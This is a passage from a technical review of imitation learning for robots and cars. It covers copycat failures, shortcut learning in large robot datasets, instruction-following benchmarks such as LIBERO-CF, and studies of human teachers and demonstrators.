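The policies in the 2019 and 2020 experiments chose one action at a time. Many current robot policies generate a chunk of future actions, often by diffusion, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a plausible movement. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well a policy's last action predicts its next one. Policies that output a single best estimate were again more predictable than the experts. Diffusion policies erred in the opposite direction, depending on their past actions about 10 to 100 times less than the experts did.

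Weak dependence on past actions is harmful when demonstrators used several strategies, because a robot has to stick to the one it has started. Torne and colleagues therefore train the policy to reconstruct its past actions as well as predict future ones, which makes it keep information that Wen and colleagues' method would partly remove. They tested this training on four real tasks that require memory, such as moving exactly two scoops. Policies without a history succeeded 15% of the time on average. Policies with a history had near-zero success on three of the four tasks under ordinary training, but averaged 70% with the new training.

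In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) attribute the trouble with histories to how few of them the demonstrations cover. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so demonstrations contain only a tiny fraction of them. A robot that fails three times to scoop something has a history unlike any in the demonstrations, even though the right next step is to try again.

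In one of Mark and colleagues' simulated tasks, a policy must type a seven-digit code on buttons that change places. A policy trained to predict 50 actions at a time performed much better on the unfamiliar histories it produced than one trained to predict 10. To see whether better features would solve the rest of the problem, they also trained the policy to predict how many buttons it had pressed, which is what it needs to remember. This improved its count on held-out demonstrations, but in the policy's own attempts, the accuracy of the count fell from 86% to 18%, and success fell from 56% to 19%. The policy had apparently learned to count from details that were reliable only when an expert was typing.

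Their own method gives the policy the current image and a few key moments instead of the full history. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, checks about once a second whether an event such as "a drawer is open" has just occurred. The table shows the success rates on real robots.

| Task | No history | Full history | Full history, reconstructing past actions | Key moments |
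|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Add two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Replace a mug | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Sort and restack a puzzle | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |

With the full history, the robot sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration. Reconstructing past actions did not help in the drawer search, where the arm pulls back the same way after finding an empty drawer and after failing to open one.

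Part of this success comes from information that is not in the demonstrations, because engineers tell the robot which past events matter for each task. More data can sometimes replace this help. On the mug task, extra demonstrations at first made the full-history policy worse, but with enough of them it matched the policy that used key moments. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), who released more than 8,300 hours of human video-game play, also report a benefit from scale in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*.

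A large training set did not prevent severe copying in a drone policy. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained the policy on about 5.5 million frames from a planner that had the location of every tree in a simulated forest. The policy received camera images, the next waypoint, its measured velocity and the last velocity command. Its typical error on held-out frames was 0.02 metres per second, but it completed none of its 60 missions.

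Lee found the cause by replacing one input at a time with its value from another frame. Replacing the image or waypoint changed the policy's command by only 0.01 metres per second, while replacing the last command changed it by 0.85 and brought it close to the correct command for the other frame. The policy was therefore steering by its own last command and barely responding to the trees.

Removing that input did not fix the problem, because the next policy copied the measured velocity. When Lee removed both, the policy began to respond to images and waypoints, but its typical error on held-out frames rose to 0.31 metres per second. One round of DAgger raised success to 21% of 180 missions. Success fell to 13% after a second round and was between 11% and 16% across four different recipes in a third. DAgger had added examples of recovery, but the policy from the first round still copied the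 last command on the planner's own frames. Lee trained each version only once, so the differences between rounds may be partly due to chance in training.

Lee's policy generated chunks of actions by flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion, so not all such methods show the weak dependence that Torne and colleagues measured. One difference is that Lee's policy received its last command directly as an input, which made that command especially easy to copy.

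Vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into robot movements, give mixed evidence on whether long histories help. A survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), recommends adding history only when a task needs it, because models can learn from long histories to rely on cues that do not cause the right action. But *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports a model that takes in long stretches of raw video, leads on four tests of memory, and does as well as the best memoryless models on ordinary tasks. Its backbone had learned to process video before robot training, which may have helped.

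### Planted and natural cues

Experimenters who plant a cue know exactly what the policy should ignore. In 2019, De Haan and colleagues planted the previous action as a cue. Experiments with planted cues predicted the basic failure well, since Wen and colleagues, and also Lee, later found policies copying the previous action when nobody had planted it.

Experiments with planted cues have been less reliable for choosing a remedy. The search over inputs found the true causes when the cue had its own inputs, but when the cue was spread across a history, the search scored lower than ordinary two-frame cloning on all four robots that Wen and colleagues could test it on. Dropout hides some inputs at random during training. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes how driving researchers had used it to hide a car's past positions in half of the training examples.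 Dropout helped against the planted cue in MountainCar and Hopper, but did worse than two-frame cloning on five of Wen and colleagues' six robots. Hiding the drone's velocity and last command in half of the training frames did not solve Lee's problem either.

A planted cue is usually the only one of its kind, so removing it solves the problem, but Lee's drone had another cue to use once the first was gone. Mark and colleagues saw another difference between the laboratory and ordinary use. In simulation, adding the full history did not cause the collapse that earlier studies had reported, but on real robots, policies with the full history did worse than policies with none in two of the four tasks. They suspect that changing backgrounds and noise in sensors and motors added misleading cues.

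The Atari results are more encouraging. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested eight methods individually, and their ranking by average improvement was almost the same with and without the planted display (a rank correlation of about 0.9). The main exception was a method that hides whole objects during training, which tied for first without the display and came fourth with it. But both rankings used the same games and players, and a method can raise scores in an ordinary game without reducing causal confusion.

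Misleading cues can also appear within a single image, where shortening the history does not remove them. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) shows this for ACT, a policy that predicts chunks of actions and performs worse when the test scene differs from the training scene. In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), experimenters trained vision-language-action models on two tasks, each with a visual cue that matched the instruction. When they later paired an instruction with the wrong cue, the standard model followed the cue.

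In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used visually altered recordings to train an encoder that separates task-related information from the scene's appearance. They then trained policies to predict the encoder's task-related summary of what comes next. On LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that includes visual changes nobody had linked to a particular action, their method succeeded 69.1% of the time, 11.4 percentage points more than the best alternative.

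## Large robot and driving datasets with many demonstrators

A larger dataset makes a misleading cue less useful for predicting actions if the added recordings show the cue without the action that usually accompanies it. A policy that relied on the cue would predict those recordings badly. More drivers and roads make such recordings more likely but don't guarantee them.

### More hours of driving

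For *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) recorded 2.5 million frames, or about 58 hours, of the built-in navigation system of the video game Grand Theft Auto V driving 1,000 random routes. Every 30 seconds, they added noise to the controls so that the data would include recoveries from errors. They then compared two networks of the same design that received an overhead view of the road, one of which also received the path the car had just taken.

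| | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Average distance between interventions | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions per 100 metres | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions per 100 metres | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Perplexity measures how badly a network predicts the expert's actions, so lower is better. The network given the past path predicted the expert better but drove much worse, which de Haan and colleagues cite as strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic driving. The exact size of the gap is less certain because results varied widely between runs. This variation is probably also why the table's distances and rates do not convert into each other.

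Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), working at the self-driving car company Waymo, found in *ChauffeurNet* that 30 million examples "are still not enough" for behavioural cloning to handle complex driving. They hid the car's past positions in some training examples, added artificially disturbed driving to the data, penalised undesirable events and encouraged progress. The resulting model could drive a real car. The penalties specified part of a driver's intent directly, so the network no longer had to infer that part from the recordings.

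More data can even make driving worse. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) used an expert program with full information about the scene to record 100 hours of driving in the CARLA simulator. Beyond a certain amount, extra demonstrations helped less, and performance in unfamiliar surroundings sometimes fell. They argue that this happens because most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so extra hours add many examples of those and few of the rare reactions that matter in traffic.

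They also describe an "inertia problem". Their network received the car's speed as an input because a single image was not enough to determine when to accelerate or brake. But the network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so the car stopped too often and, like Cowling's robot arm, had trouble setting off. If a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the computer saves ten frames per second, the data contain 299 examples of staying still and one of setting off. Recording 100 hours of such driving instead of ten does not change that ratio.

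To reduce the problem, Codevilla and colleagues trained the network to also predict the car's speed from the image. This encouraged it to use visible evidence, such as a traffic light or free space ahead, instead of the speed reading.

Wang and Codevilla each used a single program as the expert, so their results concern the effect of adding data from one demonstrator. The largest robot datasets combine recordings by many people in many laboratories.

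### Tasks tied to scenes in robot datasets

Open X-Embodiment (OXE) is a collection of robot datasets with more than a million recorded episodes. Different groups recorded these datasets independently, each with its own robots, rooms and tasks. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, argue that this structure encourages policies to rely on the wrong cues.

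In a simulator, three policies trained on OXE received the instruction to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently went to pick up a coke can. The two tasks come from different parts of OXE, so the policies apparently chose a task based on how the scene looked.

To measure how varied each part of OXE is, Xing and colleagues used existing vision networks to turn the first image of every episode into a list of numbers, scaled to length 1. For two episodes with lists u and v, they compute

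diversity = 1 / average of exp(−t‖u − v‖²),

where the average runs over pairs of episodes from the same sub-dataset. The number t determines how close two images must be to count as similar, and the main comparison uses t = 20. If every pair were 0.1 apart, diversity would be 1.2, and if every pair were 0.5 apart, it would be about 148. The same formula applied to pairs from different sub-datasets gives their disparity. Dividing disparity by diversity gives a measure of fragmentation, which is high when each sub-dataset is a tight cluster far from the others.

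OXE's sub-datasets were far less diverse than ordinary image datasets. Even DROID, which was designed to increase diversity, scored several orders of magnitude lower. The sub-datasets also barely overlapped, and some split into separate clusters. The written instructions were more alike than the images, since most research groups teach similar skills such as picking things up. Xing and colleagues suspect that networks learn the large visual differences first and neglect the smaller differences in wording.

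They also calculate how strongly such a dataset ties tasks to viewpoints. Their measure is

2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

where u is now the task and v the viewpoint, H is the uncertainty about each, and I is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The result is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. For two equally large sub-datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, it equals 4/(C + 4), where C adds up the uncertainty about task and viewpoint within each sub-dataset.

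With one task and one viewpoint per sub-dataset, C is 0 and the viewpoint fully determines the task. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, combined independently, C is 8 bits and the measure falls to 1/3. More variety within each sub-dataset lowers the measure further but never to zero, because the viewpoint still identifies which sub-dataset a task came from. The measure reaches zero if the two sub-datasets share all their tasks and viewpoints in equal proportions.

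Xing and colleagues tested these ideas on LIBERO, the simulated manipulation tasks described earlier. For training, they paired one range of camera viewpoints with one set of object positions, and a second range with a second set. They then swapped the pairings for testing. When the viewpoints within each range were nearly the same and the two ranges were far apart, the policies did whichever task had been paired with the viewpoint in training, and their success rate was zero. Widening each range or moving the two closer together reduced this reliance on viewpoint in all three models tested, including π0, which had already learned from large robot datasets. The policies stopped following the viewpoint before they began to succeed at the right task.

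Adding variety can also strengthen the link between task and viewpoint. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, one model's success rate fell to zero on tests that swapped the pairings. Judged by the number of viewpoints alone, the second dataset would have seemed more diverse.

They then trained π0 on a real arm, using demonstrations with one object recorded by one camera and demonstrations with a second object recorded by another. They tried two remedies and tested each policy with the camera-object pairings swapped. People scored how far each policy did the task paired with that viewpoint in training.

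| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One object per camera | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object recorded by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With artificial images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Each of the first two objects was still recorded from only one camera, but demonstrating the third from both was enough to show that viewpoint does not determine the task. If each camera records equally many demonstrations of its own object and the shared one, the measure above falls from 1 to 0.4. The new demonstrations also enlarged the training set, which may explain part of the gain in success, although more data with the old pairings would still have tied each viewpoint to one task.

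Xing and colleagues deliberately created this link themselves, and they acknowledge that they did not identify which cues policies trained on all of OXE rely on.

*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that variety was more useful than similarity to the final task. It compared three samples of the same size from AgiBot World, which has over a million recordings from one type of robot. A policy was trained on each sample, then trained further on four target tasks, including pouring water and folding shorts. The policy that started with a few kinds of scene scored 0.33 out of 1, and the one that started with the most relevant tasks scored 0.36. The one that started with a sample of every task scored 0.46, even though that sample contained fewer examples of the skills the target tasks needed.

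### Changing the scene or the instruction

Several tests in 2025 and 2026 changed a trained policy's visual input or instructions. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on altered LIBERO scenes, robot arms reached for a bottle's old position. As with the green-ball robot, a policy may fail after such a change because it lacks skill, not because it inferred the wrong task.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven aspects of the scenes one at a time and tested ten models. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for three of the models.

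| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

The large drops in performance from a new viewpoint or starting pose are weak evidence about intent, because a policy that had learned the intended task perfectly might still misjudge where its arm was. The layout results are more informative. Several models coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target object moved, so they had probably learned to reach for a location rather than for the object.

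Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success only slightly because the model was barely using the words. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

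Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built the LIBERO-CF benchmark around this last test in *When Vision Overrides Language*. The benchmark gives a policy new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes and measures how often the policy completes the new task and how often it completes the old one. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Old instruction | No instruction | New instruction: new task done | New instruction: old task done |
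|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

The last column is the clearest evidence that these policies learned the wrong thing. It shows robots in familiar scenes competently completing the old task, which nobody had asked them to do.

Some of the failures on the new tasks reflect a lack of skill. π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of runs but finished the task in only 13.2%. But when Fang and colleagues removed the old object from one set of scenes, average success on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%, so in some of the failures the old object had been drawing the models away from tasks they could do.

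In most LIBERO scenes, a policy can predict the demonstrators' actions without the instruction. The main exception is LIBERO-Goal, which has ten tasks with different goals in a single scene, so the policy needs the instruction. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 both succeeded about 10% of the time there, which is what a robot would achieve by always doing the same task.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) also reports tests in which experimenters swapped the instruction within a scene. π0.5 completed the instructed task in 28% of these runs, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%.

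Fang and colleagues propose a correction that needs no new demonstrations. At each step, the computer calculates one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

action = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Here a₀ is the action without the instruction, a₁ is the action with it, and ω sets the strength. If the policy would move the gripper 10 cm to the left given only the image, and 6 cm given the instruction as well, then with ω = 2 it moves the gripper only 2 cm to the left. In the best version, which uses a separately trained network for a₀, π0.5's success on new instructions rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and the share of runs in which it did the old task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. The method can only amplify the policy's existing response to the instruction.

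Newer models do much better on some of these tests. In 2025, Fei and colleagues ran existing models on their full benchmark of about 10,000 altered tasks, and the best succeeded 69.6% of the time. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports success rates of 87.8% for its new model and 85.7% for π0.5. The new model succeeds 98.2% of the time on the original tasks, and it still has difficulty with changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects.

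Most changes in LIBERO-Plus leave the demonstrated task as the right one, so a policy can ignore the instruction and repeat what it saw in that scene without losing points. A high score therefore doesn't show that the problem of intent is nearly solved. π0.5 scores 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus and 13.2% on LIBERO-CF, although the two tests may have used differently trained versions. Two of the changes in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark are harder to pass this way. One swaps the positions of objects and the other asks for a different object, and *APT* (2026) points out that replaying a movement from training fails both. When they changed the positions of objects in LIBERO-Goal, Zhou and colleagues measured 38% success for π0.5 and zero for OpenVLA and π0.

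Studies of how models process instructions also have mixed results. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff, 2026) found that π0.5 and another recent model, GR00T N1.7, reacted strongly to words of direction and to an empty instruction, but comparatively little to the name of an object that was not there. In *LA4VLA* (2026), "move upward" and "move downward" produced clearly different movements when the model saw the image paired with the instruction, but the difference largely disappeared with another image of the same scene.

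Two recent benchmarks help reveal such weaknesses, which a high average score can hide. *InstructMove* (2026) uses scenes where several actions are plausible and only the instruction determines which is right. It also distinguishes failures caused by misunderstanding from those caused by poor control. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) compares each policy's scores before and after a change.

More varied training data can help, but mainly with the kinds of variation it contains. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional recordings with altered scenes. Its overall score on their benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with changed viewpoints rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with changed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

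### Several people showing the same task

Several demonstrators should help a learner separate one person's habits from the task, because they are unlikely to all make the same needless swerve. But they also differ in skill and strategy, which can make a policy harder to train.

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator with 300 by six operators (two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced). In one simulated task, a robot had to pick up a square nut and fit it onto a rod. The table gives success rates for ordinary behavioural cloning and for a version with a memory of earlier steps.

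| Demonstrations | Ordinary cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 200 from one experienced operator | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 300 from all six operators | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| 100 from the two best of the six | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| The same 100, plus 100 from the two weakest | 46.7% | 73.3% |

The weakest operators' demonstrations made ordinary cloning worse but improved cloning with memory, possibly because memory helps a policy stick to one of several strategies, as in the earlier experiments with long histories.

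All six operators had the same goal, and the tests used the same task as the training. So the experiment shows how mixed demonstrations affect skill, but it cannot show whether six people convey the goal better than one.

Shi and colleagues separate differences in operators' strategies from differences in their speed. When pushing a block, one person may approach from the left and another from the right. Both strategies work, and Shi and colleagues want the policy to keep them. Operators also make the same movement at different speeds, which creates conflicting training targets for a policy that predicts a fixed number of future actions at once. From the same starting image, it has to match a fast operator's long movement and a slow operator's short one.

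To correct for this, they train a second network to predict the usual speed for each scene, then adjust the recordings to match. Suppose a fast operator moves the gripper 10 cm in the period the policy predicts, a slow one moves it 5 cm, and the usual distance is 7.5 cm. They take three quarters of that period from the fast recording and stretch it to the full length, and take one and a half periods from the slow recording and compress them to the same length. Both examples then show a 7.5 cm movement along the operator's original path.

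This raised the average score on the four target tasks from 0.46 to 0.53, the same gain as using 2.5 times the data in the first stage of training. In a separate test on two of the tasks, 60 adjusted demonstrations did better than 120 unadjusted ones. The method would not suit a game such as table tennis, where speed is part of the skill.

Averaging does not remove a habit that all the operators share. In the earlier equation a = a* + ε, the error ε can be split into an error common to everyone, an error particular to each person, and random slips. Suppose each worker habitually lifts a component too high or too low, typically by 3 cm. If these errors are independent, the average over nine workers will typically be off by 1 cm, because the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. But if all nine learned from a training video that showed them lifting 4 cm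 higher than necessary, their average will stay about 4 cm too high, no matter how many more people trained on the same video are added.

Large projects can create shared habits through the way they collect data. A standard procedure, a single type of remote control or a fixed camera makes recordings more consistent, but any incidental feature of that set-up then appears in all of them. Shi's speed adjustment tends to shorten a pause before each grasp if only one operator makes it, but a pause that every operator makes is part of the usual speed and stays in the data.

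More operators would not have made the LIBERO policies follow instructions either, because each new person, given the same scene and instruction, would also have put the salad dressing in the basket. This parallels the theorem that equally patient experts in identical environments leave the same part of the reward undetermined, however many there are. Extra operators would help only if they did different tasks in the same scene, or the same task in different scenes.

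A crowd can also show a robot which features of an example are optional. In the 2014 paper *Accelerating Imitation Learning through Crowdsourcing*, Chung, Forbes and colleagues had a robot build flat pictures out of coloured blocks. When one user built a tree that was too difficult for the robot to copy, the robot asked online workers to design their own trees, which gave it other ways to arrange the blocks. The user chose one of the designs that the robot had selected, and the robot built it successfully.

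The experimenters also collected 100 examples each of eight other objects, such as a house and a turtle, and the robot learned to recognise which object a new arrangement represented. But the workers had been told what to build and, in these data, what each colour stood for. The robot therefore got the goal from those labels and learned a range of ways to reach it from the crowd's examples.

The designs in that range that were easiest to build were often poor pictures, so Chung and colleagues asked other workers to rate the designs. Eleven participants then compared designs chosen for ease, for ease and rating, and for ease and likeness to their own model. Their preferences went in the expected direction but were not statistically significant. Some workers also ignored the instructions or submitted the same design repeatedly from several accounts, so a large number of submissions did not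 always come from many independent demonstrators.

### Robots and cars in use

Bansal and colleagues' test drive shows that a policy trained partly on demonstrations can control a real car, but not how often such a car would rely on a misleading cue in everyday traffic. The robot experiments by Fei, Fang and Zhou were mostly or entirely in simulation, and Xing's real-world tests used a single laboratory arm. Xing and colleagues call for long-term studies of robots in use to find out whether new shortcuts appear over time.

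The usual public measures, such as counts of safety-driver interventions, would not show why a driving network failed. If a safety driver takes over because a car will not leave a junction, the count does not show whether the network had learned to associate low speed with staying still or had failed to detect that the road was clear. To find out, an investigator would need recordings from before each failure, information about the training data, and the ability to rerun the same policy with the suspected cue changed.

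Developers can avoid some of these ties by planning what they record. According to Xing and colleagues, the makers of π0.5 and of Google's Gemini Robotics largely avoid OXE and use data in which they hold some factors fixed and deliberately vary others. But π0.5 still did the old task in most of Fang's tests after further training on LIBERO. A customer who adapts such a model with demonstrations of one task at one workbench may recreate the same conditions, no matter how varied the original data were.

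## Studies of people as teachers and imitators

A cook who has handled raw chicken may rinse their hands quickly at home, but wash them thoroughly and in full view when teaching a beginner. The extra care signals that raw meat must not touch the other food. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to distinguish doing a task from showing someone how to do it. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. If the demonstrator is teaching, a learner that takes this into account can draw stronger conclusions from the same movements.

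### Choosing an informative demonstration

Ho and colleagues model a teacher in three steps:

1. Someone who is only doing the task follows the Boltzmann model, choosing better actions more often. This gives P_doing(j | R), the probability of taking path j if the reward function is R.
2. An observer who starts with no preference among the possible reward functions works backwards from the path: P_observing(R | j) = P_doing(j | R) / Σ P_doing(j | R'), where the sum runs over all the reward functions R'.
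3. A teacher chooses each path with a probability proportional to P_observing(R | j)^α. The larger α is, the more strongly the teacher favours the paths that best reveal R.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows it may use the pavement but has to find out whether it may cross the grass. Suppose people who may use the grass take it half the time, and people who may not always keep to the pavement. If the robot sees someone on the grass, it knows that the grass is allowed, but if it sees someone on the pavement, the chance that the grass is allowed falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A teacher who wants to convey that the grass is allowed should therefore prefer the grass. The parameter α sets the strength of this preference, and the teacher takes the grass 75% of the time when α = 1 and 90% of the time when α = 2.

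Ho and colleagues tested whether people behave like this. In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three marked squares, one of which held a reward. One group earned a bonus for reaching it. The other group, the teachers, had to show a partner where it was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner then did. When the reward was up and to the right, going right first could look like heading for a different square in the lower right corner. The teachers averaged 1.82 out of 3 on a score for taking the less ambiguous route, and the others averaged 1.05. The teachers did this even though the end of the path alone showed where the reward was.

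In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or deducted 2 points per tile, which made eight possible reward functions. Some participants were teachers, who expected a partner to watch them and then cross a different grid. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while the teachers visited several safe colours and stepped back and forth between them. The teachers returned to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that did not account for teaching recovered the rewards more accurately from the teachers' paths than from the others' paths.

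Both groups earned about the same number of points, because extra steps on safe tiles didn't lose them any. On a production line, where detours take time, such demonstrations would be more useful to a learner that looks for a goal behind the movements than to one that copies them.

### Wrongly assuming a teacher

Ho, Cushman and colleagues point out that a pause or an exaggerated movement takes on special meaning only if the demonstrator and the observer both understand that it is meant to communicate something. A robot watching a demonstration may not know whether a particular pause or movement is meant to communicate.

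Suppose the robot sees someone on the pavement and assumes they are a perfect teacher. It concludes that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on it if it were allowed. If the person was only walking home, this may be wrong, but the robot is certain, so it has no reason to seek more evidence. Now suppose the person is a teacher and the robot assumes they are only walking home. It still gives the grass a one-in-three chance of being allowed, although the teacher has ruled that out. Its best guess is correct but less confident than it could be.

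Milli and Dragan prove that wrongly assuming teaching is at least as costly as failing to recognise it, whatever the task. They rank the four combinations from best to worst, allowing for ties:

1. The person teaches, and the robot assumes so.
2. The person teaches, but the robot assumes they are only doing the task. The robot cannot do better here than by responding in the best possible way to a teacher.
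3. The person only does the task, and the robot assumes so. A teacher would do at least as well with this robot, because they adapt their behaviour to it.
4. The person only does the task, but the robot assumes teaching. The robot cannot do better here than by responding in the best possible way to someone who is only doing the task.

The proof holds even if people are irrational in many ways, as long as the robot does no worse when they try to teach it than when they behave normally.

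Milli and Dragan then gave both kinds of robot the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. As the proof predicts, assuming teaching when people were only doing the task led to significantly worse guesses than the opposite mistake. But the robot that assumed teaching also did slightly worse than the other robot when people were trying to teach, although the theory predicts that it should do better. That difference was not statistically significant.

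Part of the explanation is that people vary. The model of a teacher was the better fit for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. In simulations where the other 30% simply did the task, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. Even at 90%, the robot that assumed teaching would still have been ahead, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

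Giving the robot a model that predicted the teachers' behaviour much better did not improve its guesses. Milli and Dragan prove that a model that predicts behaviour better can lead to worse inferences about goals. In their example, one goal is twice as common as the other, but the robot assumes that they are equally common. With an exact model of people's behaviour, the robot is undecided when it sees an action that fits both goals. A less accurate model exaggerates how often people with the more common goal take that action, which happens to offset the robot's wrong assumption about how common the goals are. The example is contrived, but it shows that engineers cannot judge a model of demonstrators only by how well it predicts demonstrations.

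All the human data come from one small game, so they cannot show how often assuming that a person is teaching would backfire in other settings. Milli and Dragan suggest building robots that are easier to teach instead of ones that rely on a detailed theory of teaching.

### How well untrained people teach

Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, compared ordinary people's examples with the best possible ones. People taught a humanoid robot called Simon what counts as a "house" by arranging two paper shapes, one above the other, and telling it whether the result was a house. A house was a pink triangle above a square, whatever the size of either piece or the colour of the square. The robot learned from labelled examples rather than recordings of a task, but it still had to work out which features mattered.

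Each figure has six properties: the colour, shape and size of each piece. After one example of a house, any combination of these properties might be essential, so 2⁶ = 64 rules remain. The best teacher needs only four more examples:

- A second house that differs in all three irrelevant properties leaves 8 rules.
- A figure that is not a house because only the top colour is wrong leaves 4.
- Two more such figures, one with the wrong top shape and one with the wrong bottom shape, leave 2 rules and then 1.

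The last three examples are needed for the same reason that the teacher in the green-ball room could not rule out "grip anything" by gripping more balls.

Of 24 people who taught the robot Simon without advice, 22 sensibly began with a house. Only two gave an example that changed all three irrelevant properties at once, and only about a third of the examples of non-houses were as informative as possible. Six people narrowed the robot's possible rules to the single correct one, using 10.7 examples on average.

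Cakmak and Thomaz then had 20 people teach a simulated Simon, first without advice and then with it. For the second round, which used a new concept, they asked ten people to use as few examples as possible and explained the best strategy to the other ten. The early score in the table measures how well the robot classified figures over the first five examples, where 1 is perfect. The best strategy would score 0.82.

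| | Real robot, no advice | Simulated robot, no advice | Asked to be brief | Given the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot left with only the correct rule | 25% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Robot classified every figure correctly | 58% | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Early score | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

Explaining the strategy made teaching much faster, but people still rarely finished teaching the concept. Seven of the ten teachers followed the advice about positive examples. Most had trouble with the negative ones, often changing the same property again instead of moving to the next. For example, once a teacher has shown that an ice cream with a green cone does not count, showing one with a pink cone adds no information.

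People also stopped too early because the robot seemed to have learned. Simon answered test questions by majority vote among the remaining rules, so it could get nearly every figure right while several rules were still possible. Each group had only ten people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Cakmak and Thomaz expect the difficulties to grow in more realistic tasks, and they propose that people supply the positive examples and the robot ask about the rest.

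### What the teacher can see

A careful teacher can still give a misleading demonstration if they cannot see everything the robot can. Delson's method had to guard against the opposite problem, in which the person sensed something the robot could not.

*Using perspective taking to learn from ambiguous demonstrations* (Breazeal, Berlin and colleagues, 2006) describes a teacher who wants a robot, Leonardo, to switch on all the buttons on a table. There are four buttons, but barriers hide the two blue ones from the teacher. The teacher switches on the two visible buttons and considers the task done. Leonardo can see that the blue buttons are still off, and leaving them off could look like part of the task.

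The robot Leonardo keeps one record of everything its cameras detect and another of only what the teacher could have seen from where they stand. It looks for a goal that fits each record. From the teacher's viewpoint, the best explanation is "switch on any button", while from the robot's viewpoint it is "switch on the buttons we can both see". Since these goals call for different actions, Leonardo points at a hidden button with a questioning look. The teacher removes the barrier and confirms that the goal includes that button.

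Comparing the two viewpoints revealed the ambiguity, but only the teacher's answer resolved it, because the teacher might have hidden the blue buttons on purpose. Breazeal and colleagues presented a single worked demonstration with four buttons and did not test the method on a group of teachers. *Show or Tell?* used a teaching game and found that differences in what teacher and learner perceived harmed teaching in words more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information.

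### What children copy

Young children can infer a goal from demonstrations that never achieve it. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) gave forty 18-month-olds five unfamiliar objects, such as a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard. Ten first saw an adult use each object successfully. Another ten saw only failed attempts, such as the adult's hand slipping off the dumbbell. The remaining 20 saw no demonstration or watched the adult handle the objects in other ways.

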